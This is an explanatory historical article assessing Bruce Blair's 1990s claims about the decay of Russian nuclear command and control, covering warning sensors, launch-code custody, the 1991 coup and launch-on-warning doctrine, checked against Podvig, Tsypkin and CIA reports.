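# Bruce Blair on Russian nuclear command and control in the 1990s

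## Who was Bruce Blair, and what command system did he study?

Bruce Blair (1947–2020) was an American specialist in nuclear command and control, the people, machines and procedures a state uses to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and to send the order to the crews who would fire them. Through the 1990s he warned that Russia was losing control of the nuclear forces it had inherited from the Soviet Union. He worried that leaders might order a strike because of a false warning (mistaken launch), that someone without legitimate authority might fire a weapon (unauthorized launch), or that a malfunction or mishandling might set off a missile (accidental launch).

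Blair began his career at the lowest level of the American nuclear command system. According to a short National Park Service biography, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, working 24-hour shifts in an underground bunker as launch control officer for ten Minuteman II nuclear missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. The MacArthur Foundation's *Bruce G. Blair* (1999) lists a Yale doctorate in 1984 and a post at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. From 1987 to 2000 he worked at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

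Blair was almost certainly never a colonel in US Strategic Command, although Frontline's *Bruce Blair*, an interview that the American public-television series put online, introduces him as a former one. A launch officer who leaves after two years, or even four, is far below that rank, and Strategic Command did not exist until 1992. His authority on Russia comes from what he learned later, as a civilian.

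### The record of the 1990s

Blair put his case on record in several forms, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

- *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) is a scholarly book. He built it on talks with American and Russian experts, among them Russian launch officers who had served in the land-based missile force and on submarines.
- *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995) is a second Brookings book, part description of both sides' war plans and part argument for taking all nuclear weapons off alert. Condensed excerpts appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998).
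- On 22 August 1995 he gave a prepared statement and oral evidence to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, at a hearing on nuclear smuggling and poorly guarded weapons.
- On 13 March 1997 he testified to a House subcommittee. Brookings posted the text on 17 March as *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), detargeting being the 1994 US-Russian pledge to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's country. It is a policy statement without footnotes, and he concedes in it that his assessment runs against the prevailing wisdom in the US government.
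- His testimony of 31 March 1998, *Hearings on The Changing Strategic Landscape of Nuclear Policy*, is mostly advocacy. It deals briefly with Russian decay and at length with de-alerting, which means physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to make a weapon ready for launch.
- *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* (July 1998) is a working paper for the commission on missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired. It sets out most of his argument in one place. Ten of the fifteen works in its reference list are wholly or partly his own.
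- The Frontline interview dates from about 1998, since he mentions a strike of February 1997 as "a year or two ago". It consists of spoken answers, which the editors shortened.

These items overlap heavily, so a claim that appears in three of them does not have three independent sources. For example, the passage on how the General Staff, the top Russian military command, would fire its missiles appears in nearly the same words in the 1997 testimony and the 1998 paper.

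Blair got much of his information from people, including the former launch officers and a Soviet collaborator, Gennady Pavlov, who had thirty years' experience in Soviet nuclear systems. The two men appeared before a Senate subcommittee in September 1991, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), they were then comparing the American and Soviet command systems. Blair also cited Russian exercises, telling the House in 1997 that "we have observed" the command system practising quick launches many times, though he did not say who "we" were. He also used intelligence that had leaked to the press, notably a CIA report, *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

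Outsiders could check very little of this. Blair told Frontline that "we haven't studied the blueprints" of the safeguards on submarines, and he reminded the House that the detargeting pledge came with no means of verification. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the 2001 reference book edited by Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has the same problem. According to a note to the chapter, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and Blair's 1995 book is the most complete open description and the main source. Where the chapter agrees with Blair, then, it often isn't independent confirmation.

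### From the sensors to the launch crews

Subject to that caution, the main steps between a suspected attack and a launch are fairly clear. This account of them draws on Blair, the 2001 chapter, and Podvig's (2025) working paper, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, which relies on Russian histories, memoirs and interviews.

1. Satellites watch for missile launches from US territory, and ground radars then pick up whatever is flying towards Russia. Together with their command posts they make up the early warning system. Some submarine launches fall outside the satellites' view. For those the radars can raise the alarm alone, probably after tracking the target for longer.
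2. The system's command centre grades the alarm ("a single target", "a group of targets", "a massive launch") and passes it to the air defence command post and the central command post of the General Staff. Officers there judge whether it is credible. A large enough alarm may go to the top automatically.
3. The duty officer at the General Staff opens a conference call over a dedicated network. As far as anyone outside knows, the call has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
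4. Each of the three has a nuclear briefcase, or Cheget, a portable terminal that displays the warning data and lets its holder give permission for nuclear use. It does not fire anything. In Podvig's account the three first use it to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the command system is physically unable to carry a launch order, and the preliminary command connects it up so that it can.
5. If the leaders decide to strike, the General Staff turns their decision into a launch order. The message contains a code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen form of attack, and the codes that unlock the weapons.
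6. Crews in the missile regiments and on submarines receive the order and carry out the launch. Alternatively, according to Blair, the General Staff can fire the land-based missiles itself by remote control, from war rooms near Moscow, at Chekhov, at Penza and elsewhere, and bypass the crews altogether.

Blair and Podvig disagree about whether Russian leaders would give the order before the first warhead exploded. They differ much less about the machinery.

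The briefcase gets most of the public attention, which Blair thought was misplaced. He told Frontline that the permission code inside it is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a missile strike. It is not sufficient because the signal goes to people, mainly at General Staff headquarters, who decide whether it is authentic and how to respond before they compose the message with the actual launch and unlock codes. It is not necessary because the General Staff already holds those codes and could send them without hearing from the president. Blair said the American system was identical in this respect, since the president carries codes for giving permission while the military holds the codes that launch the missiles.

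This claim is about physical ability, not legal right. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, written the year after the 1991 coup, compares physical ability to possession and legal right to ownership. "Authorizing" controls such as the briefcase confer the right to order a strike. "Enabling" codes make the missiles work, and whoever has them may be able to launch without that right.

Podvig holds that the preliminary command "positively requires" authorization from the national leadership. If so, a General Staff that held every launch code but had no preliminary command might have no way to transmit them. Blair's view still partly holds, because the chief of the General Staff is himself one of the three leaders on the call. In the 1995 book, as condensed by the Federation of American Scientists, Blair wrote that the chief could authorize retaliation alone if he lost contact with the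 president and the defence minister. Podvig says that no reliable information exists on who exactly must take part, though he thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. Blair's claim that the leader could not act alone therefore looks solid, but his claim that officers could launch without any political leader is much harder to establish.

In the 1997 testimony, Blair said that the General Staff and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had evidently shared custody of the codes until after the 1991 coup. He said the General Staff had since held them alone in peacetime, with plans to distribute them widely in a crisis. According to the CIA report, command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, had the technical ability to launch without the General Staff. Blair was more cautious, describing a "lively debate" and saying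 he personally believed that the peacetime ability lay with the General Staff and its alternate posts.

Blair nevertheless told senators in 1991 that Soviet safeguards were "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States, and he was still praising the design at the end of the decade. Moscow could monitor each missile in its silo in Siberia and remotely override an unauthorized launch command, and Blair thought the United States had nothing close to that. According to the Los Angeles Times, he and Pavlov described two more differences in their Senate evidence. Soviet missiles on duty carried explosive charges that could destroy them after an accidental or mistaken launch, whereas American missiles carried such charges only on test flights. Every Soviet long-range weapon also had an electronic lock that needed a code from higher command, while American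 submarine missiles had none. Podvig, citing an interview with a Soviet specialist, adds that the designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Blair praised the system as it existed "on paper". Even on paper, submarines were a weak spot, because nobody ashore could continuously monitor a crew or override its actions. His larger reservation was that the design depended on maintenance, disciplined crews and a stable government, and he thought Russia was short of all three after 1991.

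### The August 1991 coup

Stable government had already broken down before the Soviet Union dissolved. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the KGB chairman and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. They put forward Vice-President Gennady Yanaev as the new head of state. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the evidence that Russian prosecutors gathered afterwards, which is detailed enough to trace what happened to Gorbachev's briefcase almost hour by hour.

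At 16:32 the three officers on watch with the nuclear briefcase, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from the president, lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. Soon after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering too. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the watch commander that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours. In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose General Staff division ran the president's link to the nuclear forces, heard of the break that afternoon. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By 14:00 on 19 August the briefcase crew had left Foros on orders from the General Staff. They flew to Moscow that evening in the president's plane, with the terminal's memory erased.

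In his 1998 paper, Blair stated that for three days the power to launch Soviet missiles rested with Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev.

The evidence in Tsypkin's study is hard to reconcile with this. Both men had briefcases, and Tsypkin counts both as supporters of the coup. But after Gorbachev's terminal vanished, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two, and no evidence has emerged that anyone issued one to Yanaev. Tsypkin also cites well-informed sources who described a pact among the commanders of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force to stop the plotters from commanding the strategic forces. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper, in an account repeated by The Moscow Times, that he had made all three briefcases useless himself by changing the codes. The accounts differ on who disabled the briefcases, but in both the briefcases were unusable.

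Blair knew much of this. Within five weeks of the coup, he had told the senators about the commanders' pact and called it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual officers' opposition. At the same hearing, he judged that a launch might still have been possible if the plotters had persuaded the General Staff to give Yanaev a briefcase and won over at least one of the three commanders. Judging from Tsypkin's citations, Blair's 1993 book described a rule under which Yanaev should have received a backup briefcase, and robust obstacles that kept any single part of the leadership from launching a missile. The 1998 sentence omits these qualifications, so a reader who saw only that sentence would think two men could have launched missiles at will.

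Blair's claim has some basis, though. If the briefcase only carries permission, switching off two briefcases leaves the launch codes in the General Staff's war rooms. In August 1991 the KGB, whose chairman was among the plotters, was apparently the other custodian of those codes. Blair seems to have been right about where the codes were, but careless in treating Yazov and Moiseyev as free to use them.

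The witnesses disagree about whether the General Staff could have used the codes without a president. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system of the strategic forces. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission supervising the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without presidential authorization. Tsypkin accepts Maslyukov's account and notes that Blair had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In his Senate evidence, Pavlov said that three leaders had to authorize nuclear use except in retaliation, when the launch would be "more automatic". Boldyrev may therefore have been describing the ordinary procedure and Maslyukov the exception for retaliation, but this is a guess, and no published document settles the question.

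Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal. He considers the weakness political, because the KGB cut the president's lines and the officers responsible for his briefcase tolerated it. Blair saw much the same danger the week of the coup, when he told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the greatest risk was a breakdown of control and of rational decision-making at the top.

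## What did Blair say was breaking down?

Blair thought Russia's nuclear control system was decaying in its machinery, organization and people all at once, and he called every relevant trend negative in the 1998 working paper. His evidence covered the sensors that warn of an attack, the equipment that carries orders, and the people who operate both. He rarely gave the source of a particular figure. Some of the figures are consistent with later research, but one of the most alarming claims seems to come from a single retired colonel.

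### Warning sensors

Blair considered the early warning system perhaps the most neglected part of Russia's strategic forces. Only three of its nine large modern radars worked, he wrote. Three more were inoperable or barely functional, and Russia had shut down or never finished the other three. Seven of the ten older radars, a type known in the West as Hen House, were in other former Soviet republics, whose governments might close them. Two of the nine slots for satellites watching American and Chinese missile fields were empty, and no satellite covered the oceans, where American missile submarines patrol.

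He gave no source for any of this. The best check is *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), which draws on Russian military memoirs, declassified American intelligence estimates and tracking data. The tracking data are especially useful because a warning satellite has to correct its orbit every few months, so outsiders can tell that it has stopped working when the corrections stop.

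The count of three working modern radars looks right. Blair didn't list the nine radars he counted, but Podvig describes seven sites for the main new type, a pilot version at Olenegorsk in the far north, and a different design in Belarus, which makes nine. When Blair wrote, only the pilot version and the radars at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan had entered service.

Russia had never had the use of the other six radars, though a reader of Blair alone would probably assume they had failed. His figure mostly reflects a construction programme that the Soviet collapse cut short. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to demolish the radar near Krasnoyarsk because it violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Latvia had another, at Skrunda, demolished in May 1995. Builders had not finished the remaining four, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Siberia.

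Blair's ratio for the older radars is also about right, since four of the six Hen House sites in Podvig's history were abroad. For most of the decade this did little harm. Podvig judged that the network Russia inherited covered the approaches adequately, apart from a gap to the northeast that he thought minor. The serious loss, which justified Blair's worry about political closures, came in August 1998, the month after his paper, when the old radar at Skrunda stopped work under an agreement with Latvia. A missile-defence radar near Moscow covered some of the resulting gap towards the North Atlantic, but it would detect a missile two to four minutes later than Skrunda had, out of a flight time to Moscow of perhaps 17 to 22 minutes.

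Blair was, if anything, too optimistic about the satellites. A full set consisted of nine on long elliptical orbits and one in a fixed position above the equator. Each of the nine could cover the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous cover required at least four. The extra ones guarded against failures and against sunlight blinding a sensor. According to Podvig, Russia kept eight or nine working until 1996. It had six for a while in 1997 and three by March 1998, when the elliptical-orbit satellites could not detect launches during a significant part of each day. Two empty slots would have been a fair description of 1996 but was well out of date by July 1998. The difference matters because the seven satellites left by two empty slots could still have provided continuous cover.

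The blind spot over the oceans was real, but it dated from the first Soviet satellite system. Its designers deliberately did not build it to detect submarine launches, since they did not think such launches alone threatened the Soviet strategic forces. Two newer satellites gave Russia some view of the Atlantic, one until November 1996 and the other until June 1999. Blair was therefore closer to the truth when he told Frontline that Russia had "almost no ability" to monitor the oceans from space than in his paper, where he treated Russia as having no coverage at all.

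### Command equipment

Blair wrote that the networks carrying launch orders were typically five or more years overdue for overhaul, and that some components had outlived their design life by ten years or more. Even the nuclear briefcases, he wrote, were falling into disrepair. The same figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, but that page lists Blair's paper among its sources, so it adds no independent support.

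Better support came from two Russian defence ministers. Schafer reports in *Russian Nuke Malfunctions Reported* that Igor Rodionov, minister until May 1997, said equipment in the command centres had served two or three times longer than expected. His successor, Igor Sergeyev, had commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces and usually defended them, but he too acknowledged that the system was growing old. Most command posts were more than thirty years old. Sergeyev's admission appears in two Washington Post articles by David Hoffman, which Senator Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record under *NATO Expansion* (1998).

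Blair made a warning from Rodionov central to his case. On 6 February 1997, Rodionov told a news conference that Russia might soon reach a threshold beyond which it could not control its missiles and nuclear systems. Unable to reach President Boris Yeltsin by telephone, he had also written to him that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the control systems.

American officials suspected that Rodionov was asking for money, as Under Secretary of Defense Walter Slocombe suggested in a written answer to the U.S. Senate (1997). Weldon (1997) complained in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* that some in the administration were dismissing such warnings as propaganda. Cerniello recounts in *U.S., Russian Officials Voice Confidence In Russian Control of Nuclear Forces* that Rodionov toned down his remarks the next day and reported to Yeltsin on 17 March that the control system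 was "reliable and stable". In May, standing beside the American defence secretary in Washington, Rodionov dismissed a newspaper story about faulty Russian command equipment.

Blair conceded that Rodionov's warning may have been partly a manoeuvre for funds, but pointed out that Rodionov emphatically repeated it after leaving office, when he no longer had a budget to fight for. Rodionov's retreat from the warning is also weak evidence that all was well, because he was still minister at the time and, as he later told Hoffman, his president had admonished him, "You shouldn't have said that." A better reason to be cautious about the warning is that Rodionov had spent his career in the conventional army and had no special background in nuclear command.

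Sergeyev, who did have that background, said that the rocket forces' control system was under strict control and completely ruled out unsanctioned launches, and that the forces were as ready for combat as they had been ten years earlier. But he had run those forces himself. Neither minister was disinterested, and they agreed only on the age of the equipment.

Blair's most frightening claim about equipment was that it sometimes switched itself to "combat mode" for no apparent reason. He credited this to CIA reports. The phrase comes from a report the agency produced in March 1997, which The Washington Times disclosed on 12 May. It does not appear in the published excerpts of an earlier CIA report, which leaked in October 1996. The March report cited a former officer of the rocket forces. Hoffman traced the material to Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who had written a newspaper article supporting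 Rodionov.

Bykov had worked on the military's electronic command systems only until 1991. He wrote that during his service equipment had failed, or parts of it had gone into combat mode, more than once, and he left readers to imagine what was happening now. His evidence therefore describes the Soviet system before the decay that Blair was trying to prove. The CIA and Blair also made the claim stronger when they repeated it. The CIA wrote in the present tense that the equipment "often malfunctions", and Blair wrote of "frequent malfunctions" without mentioning that the testimony was old. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the evidence was "at best, hearsay".

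Blair also left out the CIA's qualification that a switch to combat mode would not necessarily produce an unauthorized launch, since a missile would still need other things, such as target data. Bykov said that the main system could prevent an accidental launch when a silo or regiment reported being in combat mode. He also described a second fault, a "loss of regime", in which the central system dropped into neutral and could not send commands. Equipment that breaks down in these ways fails safe. Blair asked in his paper whether the ageing networks would "fail safe or deadly", but he did not answer.

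Two further claims are harder to trace. Blair wrote that utilities had cut off power to important nuclear weapons installations many times because of unpaid bills, and that seven times in the autumn of 1996 thieves had disrupted operations at some nuclear facilities by digging up communications cables for their metal. He seems to attribute both claims to the CIA. They can't both come from the leaked 1996 report, because the agency finished it that September, before most of the autumn thefts could have happened. Both claims are plausible for Russia in those years, but Blair named no sites and didn't say whether the power lines or cables served anything connected with launching a missile.

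### People

Blair's contacts close to the rocket forces and the nuclear navy told him that morale was lower than it had ever been. He told Frontline that the rocket forces had posted officers at their bases specifically to prevent suicides. He had also heard of submarine crews who deserted rather than go out on patrol, and of families who protested over pay, food and housing. Hoffman reported that 17,000 rocket force officers had no housing.

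Crews also trained less because equipment was broken and budgets had shrunk. Blair inferred that they followed safety rules less carefully. This is a sensible guess, but he offered no case of a crew breaking a nuclear safety rule.

Blair's favourite example was a strike at the institute that had designed the rocket forces' command network. He dated it to February 1997, three days before Rodionov's warning, and said it lasted one day and the director joined in. Hoffman names the institute as Impuls, near St Petersburg, places the strike in January, and reports that the staff had gone unpaid for eight months and refused to return until they were paid. The accounts differ on details, but the strike plainly happened. It is stronger evidence than general reports of low morale because it shows that the people best able to repair the system were not being paid.

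Two months after Blair's paper, violence at nuclear sites gave his worry some support. In September 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Poorer Russia, Risk Rises for Nuclear Sites*, five soldiers at the Novaya Zemlya test site killed a colleague, took hostages and tried to hijack a plane. A week later, a sailor on a nuclear submarine in Murmansk killed seven people and shut himself in the compartment that usually holds the boat's nuclear weapons. Russian officers called these isolated incidents. None of the men came near launching a weapon, but the submarine case shows that a desperate man could get close to where the weapons were kept.

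### How decay could end in a launch

Decay does not fire a missile by itself. Blair had a different mechanism in mind for each kind of launch.

A mistaken launch would start with bad information. When satellites and radars both work, officers can check one against the other. With gaps in both, they might have to judge an alarm using a single sensor, or none. Badly maintained radars and less practised operators would also produce more false alarms.

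Podvig drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same decline. In 2002 he argued that Russian officers must know how poor their warning data had become and must have stopped giving it much weight, so there was almost no chance of it causing an irreversible decision. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he added that the military had never depended on the system. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), an article on Podvig's own website, says that gaps in warning and worsening relations with the United States raised the chances of a massive launch. Podvig's argument depends on Russian officers having discounted their failing sensors. That is a reasonable inference, but he cites no order or procedure that shows it.

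An accidental launch would come from worn-out equipment, negligence or clumsy handling. This was the weakest part of Blair's case, because he had almost no evidence for it apart from the combat mode story.

He said far more about unauthorized launch. The electronic locks on the weapons were in some cases breaking down without repair, he told Frontline, and so perhaps were the alarms that would tell headquarters about tampering. Desperate commanders might then attempt something that a weakened centre could neither detect nor stop. He gave no probabilities and never drew up a formal ranking, but his remarks suggest an order, from the least worrying case upwards:

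- **A low-level crew on land.** Blair thought a successful launch by such a crew "fairly remote, but is increasing", and among the least plausible ways for control to break down. The crew would need unlock codes that it did not have.
- **A submarine crew.** With nobody ashore able to stop them, he thought it conceivable that submariners could find a way round the safeguards. Even if they failed, they could make a believable threat and use it for blackmail.
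- **A mid-level commander in a crisis.** Once the General Staff had handed out its codes, an officer who lacked the means to fire in peacetime might have them.
- **A split at the top.** Blair thought authority in Moscow, including authority over the General Staff, rested more on personal loyalty than on institutions. The 1991 coup was his precedent. He also took from the CIA the possibility that Russia's Far East might secede along with the weapons based there.

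Blair told the House in 1997 that battlefield nuclear weapons had the poorest safeguards of all, and that those built before the early 1980s had no electronic locks. The CIA considered them the weapons most at risk.

The leaked 1996 report *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* generally agrees with Blair about where the danger lay. It describes living conditions bad enough to make nuclear blackmail by disaffected units a concern, and estimates that someone with enough time could defeat any of the technical safeguards, probably within days or weeks. But it rates the prospect of an unauthorized launch or a blackmail attempt as low in normal circumstances, and treats a severe political crisis that might divide the General Staff or the nuclear commands as the main concern. This assessment is much calmer than Blair's statement to the House a few months later that Russian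 control was "tottering on the brink of collapse".

Both governments played down the leak. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CIA doubts Russia nuclear security* (1996) collects their replies. The State Department insisted that Moscow had control of its weapons, and a Pentagon spokesman called the rocket forces well disciplined and well commanded. Russian officials said much the same, except for Alexei Arbatov, deputy head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, who said that storage sites and equipment needed urgent modernization and that there was "a bit of truth" in the report.

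The most favourable first-hand account came from General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, who spent five days with the Strategic Rocket Forces in October 1997. His remarks to reporters appear in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Security of the Russian Nukes* (1998). At the Kostroma missile base, northeast of Moscow, he entered a storage bunker and saw eight nuclear warheads on a missile. He asked without notice for a demonstration by the nine guards and was impressed by it. Anyone approaching a weapon had to be with two other people, whereas the American rule required only one. He also toured command posts at every level, from the national centre to a mobile launcher, and found them "very much geared to a fail-safe mode". Any of them could block the launch of a long-range missile.

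Habiger's account is evidence against a force in collapse, and especially against the risk of a launch by a rogue land-based crew, which Blair already thought improbable. It is much less relevant to his larger worries. Habiger said that he had seen one storage site, which his hosts assured him was representative. He had not discussed weapons on submarines or bombers, and said that those needed attention next. A command post's power to block a launch would also help little if the leadership ordered one on a false warning, because the command posts would be trying to carry out the order.

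Blair's general answer to such reassurances was that safeguards only buy time. He pointed to Ukraine, which inherited strategic missiles in 1991. The Russian General Staff had estimated that Ukraine could bypass the locks on them within days or weeks. By March 1998 he had also told Congress that keeping thousands of weapons ready for immediate launch was dangerous "regardless of the strength or weakness of Russian nuclear control". If that is right, much of the dispute over Rodionov, Bykov and Habiger matters less to the policy he recommended than to his warning that control was breaking down.

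### The forecast, and what happened to the sensors

Blair told Frontline in about 1998, "There will be an incident." He said it might come in a year or in ten, but people would look back on it as "a train wreck in progress" that they should have seen coming. He did not define an incident, and he meant the forecast to hold only if nobody took the weapons off alert. A Russian expert on the command system, whom Hoffman did not name, was more guarded about the same trends, saying the system was not yet dangerous but might become so.

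The sensors did continue to decay. In May 2001 a fire at the satellite control station near Moscow cut contact with all four working warning satellites, leaving Russia without warning from space for almost four months. Podvig wrote in 2003 that there was "virtually no chance" of the early warning system ever recovering enough to support launch on warning. Ryabikhin writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that only three satellites, all of an older type, were left at the end of 2014. One had malfunctioned, and the other two gave a few hours of coverage a day. But the Russian economy had recovered by then, and Ryabikhin reports that the government put enough money into radars and satellites to modernize the system, which neither Blair nor Podvig had expected.

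## Why did Blair think quick launch made the decay dangerous?

Blair worried about failing sensors chiefly because he believed Russia planned to act on their reports within minutes. A government can tolerate poor warning if it plans to absorb an attack before answering it, but not if it plans to fire before the first warhead lands. Blair thought Russia's decline was pushing it towards quick launch while also degrading the information its leaders would need to make that decision. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) set out this reasoning in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, a Scientific American article, and Blair repeated most of it in his 1998 working paper.

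### Missiles that stayed at home

Missiles survive a surprise attack best when the attacker can't find them. Russia had submarines and mobile launchers that could hide, but it could no longer afford to send many of them out. According to Blair, the navy typically kept two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, one from the Northern Fleet and one in the Pacific. The Strategic Rocket Forces hid only one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field, each with nine single-warhead missiles. The other forty or so regiments kept their trucks in garages, where missiles were easier to destroy than in silos. Another 36 missiles, with ten warheads each, could travel by rail, but they had stayed in garrison since 1991, when Gorbachev promised to keep them there. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas 2001), a study drafted in 1998 for the American weapons laboratory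 Sandia, also cites reports that only two submarines were regularly at sea.

Everything else sat in places the United States knew about, and the newest American missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos and command bunkers. Blair concluded that the General Staff expected very little to survive, but the figures he gave varied. He told the House in March 1997 that "only a small fraction, and possibly none at all" could retaliate, while the article that November and the 1998 paper put the number in the "tens". He named no Russian document as a source for either figure.

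"Tens" fits Blair's patrol numbers if he was counting missiles. Two submarines with sixteen missiles each, plus one or two mobile regiments, make 41 to 50. But many of those missiles had several warheads, and Blair and colleagues estimated that two submarines carried 128 to 400 warheads. So Russia could still have destroyed more than a hundred targets after an attack, provided the order reached the submarines. For nothing to survive, Russia would also have had to lose the submarines at sea or the means of commanding them, and Blair didn't explain which he had in mind.

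In Blair's account, the General Staff solved the problem by planning to launch on warning. It kept silo missiles ready for this, as well as some submarines at their piers and some mobile missiles in their garages. He told the House in 1997 that Russia could launch nearly 2,000 warheads this way, but in 1998 he wrote of 2,000 to 3,000 on each side. Part of the difference may be that the 1998 total includes mobile missiles, which the 1997 description doesn't mention and which would add about 360 warheads. His argument works with any of these totals.

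### Fifteen minutes

Blair described the Russian timetable at least four times, with slightly different numbers.

| Text | Detecting the attack | Deciding | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 book, excerpts from the Federation of American Scientists | Leaders confer 4–6 minutes after American lift-off | No more than 3 minutes | Permission within 10 minutes of American lift-off |
| House testimony, March 1997, Blair | 3–4 minutes | 3–4 minutes | 15 minutes |
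| Article, November 1997, Blair and colleagues | A few minutes | A few minutes | Less than 15 minutes |
| Working paper, July 1998, Blair | Not given | President decides within 10 minutes | Less than 15 minutes from detection to Russian lift-off |

According to the House figures, detection and decision together take six to eight minutes, which leaves seven to nine of the procedure's roughly 15 minutes for sending the order and launching the missiles. A land-based missile from the United States needs about 30 minutes to arrive, so the Russian missiles would leave with roughly 15 minutes to spare. A missile from a submarine in the North Atlantic, some 2,000 miles from Moscow, needs 15 minutes or less, so the procedure would finish as the warheads landed or afterward.

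If the 15 minutes begin at detection, as in the 1998 paper, and detection takes three or four minutes, Russian missiles might leave 18 or 19 minutes after the American launch. That would leave time to spare before a land-based missile arrived, but it would be far too late against a missile from a nearby submarine. Russian submarines at their piers had even less chance. Blair wrote that their crews had shown they could fire 9 to 15 minutes after receiving an order. Even if the order reached them the moment the leaders decided, their missiles would leave between 15 and 23 minutes into the attack.

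Blair knew that the timetable barely worked. He wrote in 1995 that the Russians themselves lacked confidence in it, and he told the House that America's accurate submarine missiles gave Russia a reason to launch quickly while threatening to make quick launch impossible. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated flight and detection times and found that Russia would have even less time. Russia might not detect an attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from both satellites and radars might come 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or only ten. On Blair's House figures, the steps after detection take 11 or 12 minutes, so Russian leaders would have three to six minutes to spare if confirmation came at 15 to 17 minutes, but would already be too late if it came at ten. The United States would usually have confirmation from both systems 20 to 25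 minutes before impact.

Podvig inferred from much the same calculations as Blair's that Russia could not and did not rely on launch on warning in peacetime. Blair inferred that Russian leaders would have to rush, with worse information than their Soviet predecessors had, and might order a mistaken launch. He conceded that the end of the Cold War made leaders on both sides more likely to doubt an alarm, but he thought the danger would become "much more acute" in an international or internal crisis.

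He also worried about how Russia might try to relieve the pressure. Some planners, "probably a distinct minority", were attracted to striking first. Others might cut steps out of the procedure. The Soviets had tried this in the early 1980s, when they tested a way to save a few minutes by letting political leaders fire part of the land-based force without going through the General Staff.

### Did Russia really plan to launch on warning?

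Blair's argument depends most heavily on his claim that launch on warning was Russia's "main option", and Podvig rejects this for the Soviet period. Part of his evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the commission that supervised the Soviet defence industry since the 1960s and who wrote comments in a copy of the Russian edition of Podvig's reference book. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's website, published two of them. Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike:

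- *Vstrechnyy udar* takes place before any enemy warhead lands. This is launch on warning.
- *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* takes place after some warheads have exploded but while others are still coming. This is launch under attack, although Western writers often translate the term as launch on warning.
- *Otvetnyy udar* takes place after the attack is over. Khromov called it the primary Soviet option, partly because it gave leaders more time.

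He was explicit that the order for launch under attack could go out "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's own territory.

In the resulting procedure, as Podvig described it in 2025, the leaders can send the preliminary command when an alarm arrives, and they may do so fairly readily because it launches nothing. They decide whether to fire only after the General Staff receives confirmation, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not responded. If the system worked this way, that is a serious objection to Blair's argument, because a faulty radar can produce an alarm but not an explosion.

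The history partly supports Podvig. A high-level commission considered launch on warning around 1970 but chose retaliation after the attack instead. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to launch under attack, and it hardened its missiles so they could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Khromov said this programme, especially the electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. Missiles that always launched before the first explosion would have had much less need for such protection.

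Podvig also argues that Soviet planners felt no pressure to "use or lose" their missiles, because they accepted heavy losses in advance. According to his 2025 paper, they expected about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive and to destroy 80 targets in the United States. His source is a Soviet note of about 1990, which Podvig (2021) translated. The Russian original, *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования* ("Note on mobile missile systems"), gives the 80 targets but not the 15 percent. It puts 20 percent of mobile regiments on patrol, and in 2021 Podvig assumed that these were the survivors. He counted three ten-warhead missiles on one train and about 50 single-warhead missiles on trucks, which together make 80 warheads.

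The discrepancy is small, but the note is weaker support for Podvig than it first appears. It treats 80 targets as too few, setting the requirement at 200 and a hoped-for level of 150 by the year 2000. It also describes patrols that Russia had largely given up by the time Blair wrote. By his figures, the trains no longer left their garrisons, and the truck regiments in the field had between 9 and 18 warheads. Russia could still have retaliated after an attack with the two submarines, but its ability to do so now depended much more on them.

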